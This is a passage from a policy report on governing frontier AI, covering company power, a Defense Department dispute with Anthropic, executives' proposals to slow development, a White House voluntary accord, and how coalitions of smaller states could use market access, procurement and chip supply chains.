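### Companies that hold the decisions

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, companies would still have to carry it out. Chesterman argues that state authority no longer matches the most important sources of power. A few companies control frontier development, and large parts of the economy now depend on their success.

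States keep considerable powers, but a new government can change them. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on some advanced models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Still, the directive to Anthropic shows that the US government can stop a release within days.

Governments can also use their power to weaken a company's safeguards. Anthropic clashed with the US Defense Department in early 2026 after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that the military not use its Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. A presidential memorandum in June ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues.

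Some executives say they want to slow down but cannot do it alone. Finke writes that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the World Economic Forum in 2026, but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

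Support was not universal. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Two months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of far more capable systems and urged researchers to leave the "default path".

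Amodei's three steps depend on each other. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors, much like the country that complies alone in the payoff table. Evaluators would let companies check on each other, but a private agreement among competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, so the companies would probably need a government's permission. American companies would then worry about Chinese developers, and only an agreement with China could address that worry.

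#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed Trump's voluntary accord on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). All six signatories are American, and the accord sets no limit on how quickly they develop new models.

Company support could make an international agreement more likely. Auditors would gain experience checking frontier developers, and governments could later write the auditors' methods into a treaty. Politicians also find it easier to regulate an industry that has asked for rules. But Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an auditor hired by an American company, so the accord does not provide the kind of verification that the payoff table shows is needed.

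The accord could also substitute for an agreement. A president who opposes new AI laws can point to it as proof that companies are already under control, and companies can use it to argue that binding rules are unnecessary. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. A company's support for a treaty clause that would delay its own models would therefore mean more than a general call for cooperation.

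Executives readily join international bodies when they have little to lose. Leaders from Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic sit with heads of state on the AI for Good Global Commission, which held its first meeting in July. The commission's priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, a worthwhile aim that would also bring the companies new customers.

### What other states can do together

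The Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models has the support of 32 states and the European Commission, and these supporters could start to act on it without the United States or China. If those outside the EU passed laws that let them follow the EU's orders to withdraw dangerous models, a developer that ignored the EU would lose access to all their markets at once. Small countries would gain influence without testing frontier models themselves, although they would have to rely on the EU's judgements.

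Procurement might be faster, because governments can put conditions in their own contracts without waiting for a treaty. For example, the 32 states could agree to buy AI only from developers that report serious incidents within 15 days and let an independent institute examine how they contain their agents. These conditions could apply to a company's internal tests, which ordinary sales rules do not cover well. The American memorandum on AI contracts shows that the US government, a large buyer, expects this kind of pressure to work, though it is using that pressure to remove restrictions.

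A group of smaller buyers has less power. A developer could decide the contracts were not worth the trouble, and governments that rejected every frontier model from the United States and China would have few alternatives. The US government might also retaliate on behalf of its companies.

Some countries without leading developers have much stronger leverage through the chip supply chain. In principle, the Netherlands and Japan could supply only customers that accepted safety rules. But they are unlikely to use this leverage against the United States, because both depend on it for defence and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June.

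Many governments also want both to control frontier AI and to benefit from it. The EU belongs to Pax Silica, while its Commission supports the Finnish and Norwegian call. At the Pax Silica summit, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. A coalition with such mixed interests will probably find it easiest to agree on conditions that developers can meet cheaply, such as a common incident report. It would have far less chance of imposing a cap on training, because a developer might lose more by accepting the cap than by giving up every contract the coalition could offer.
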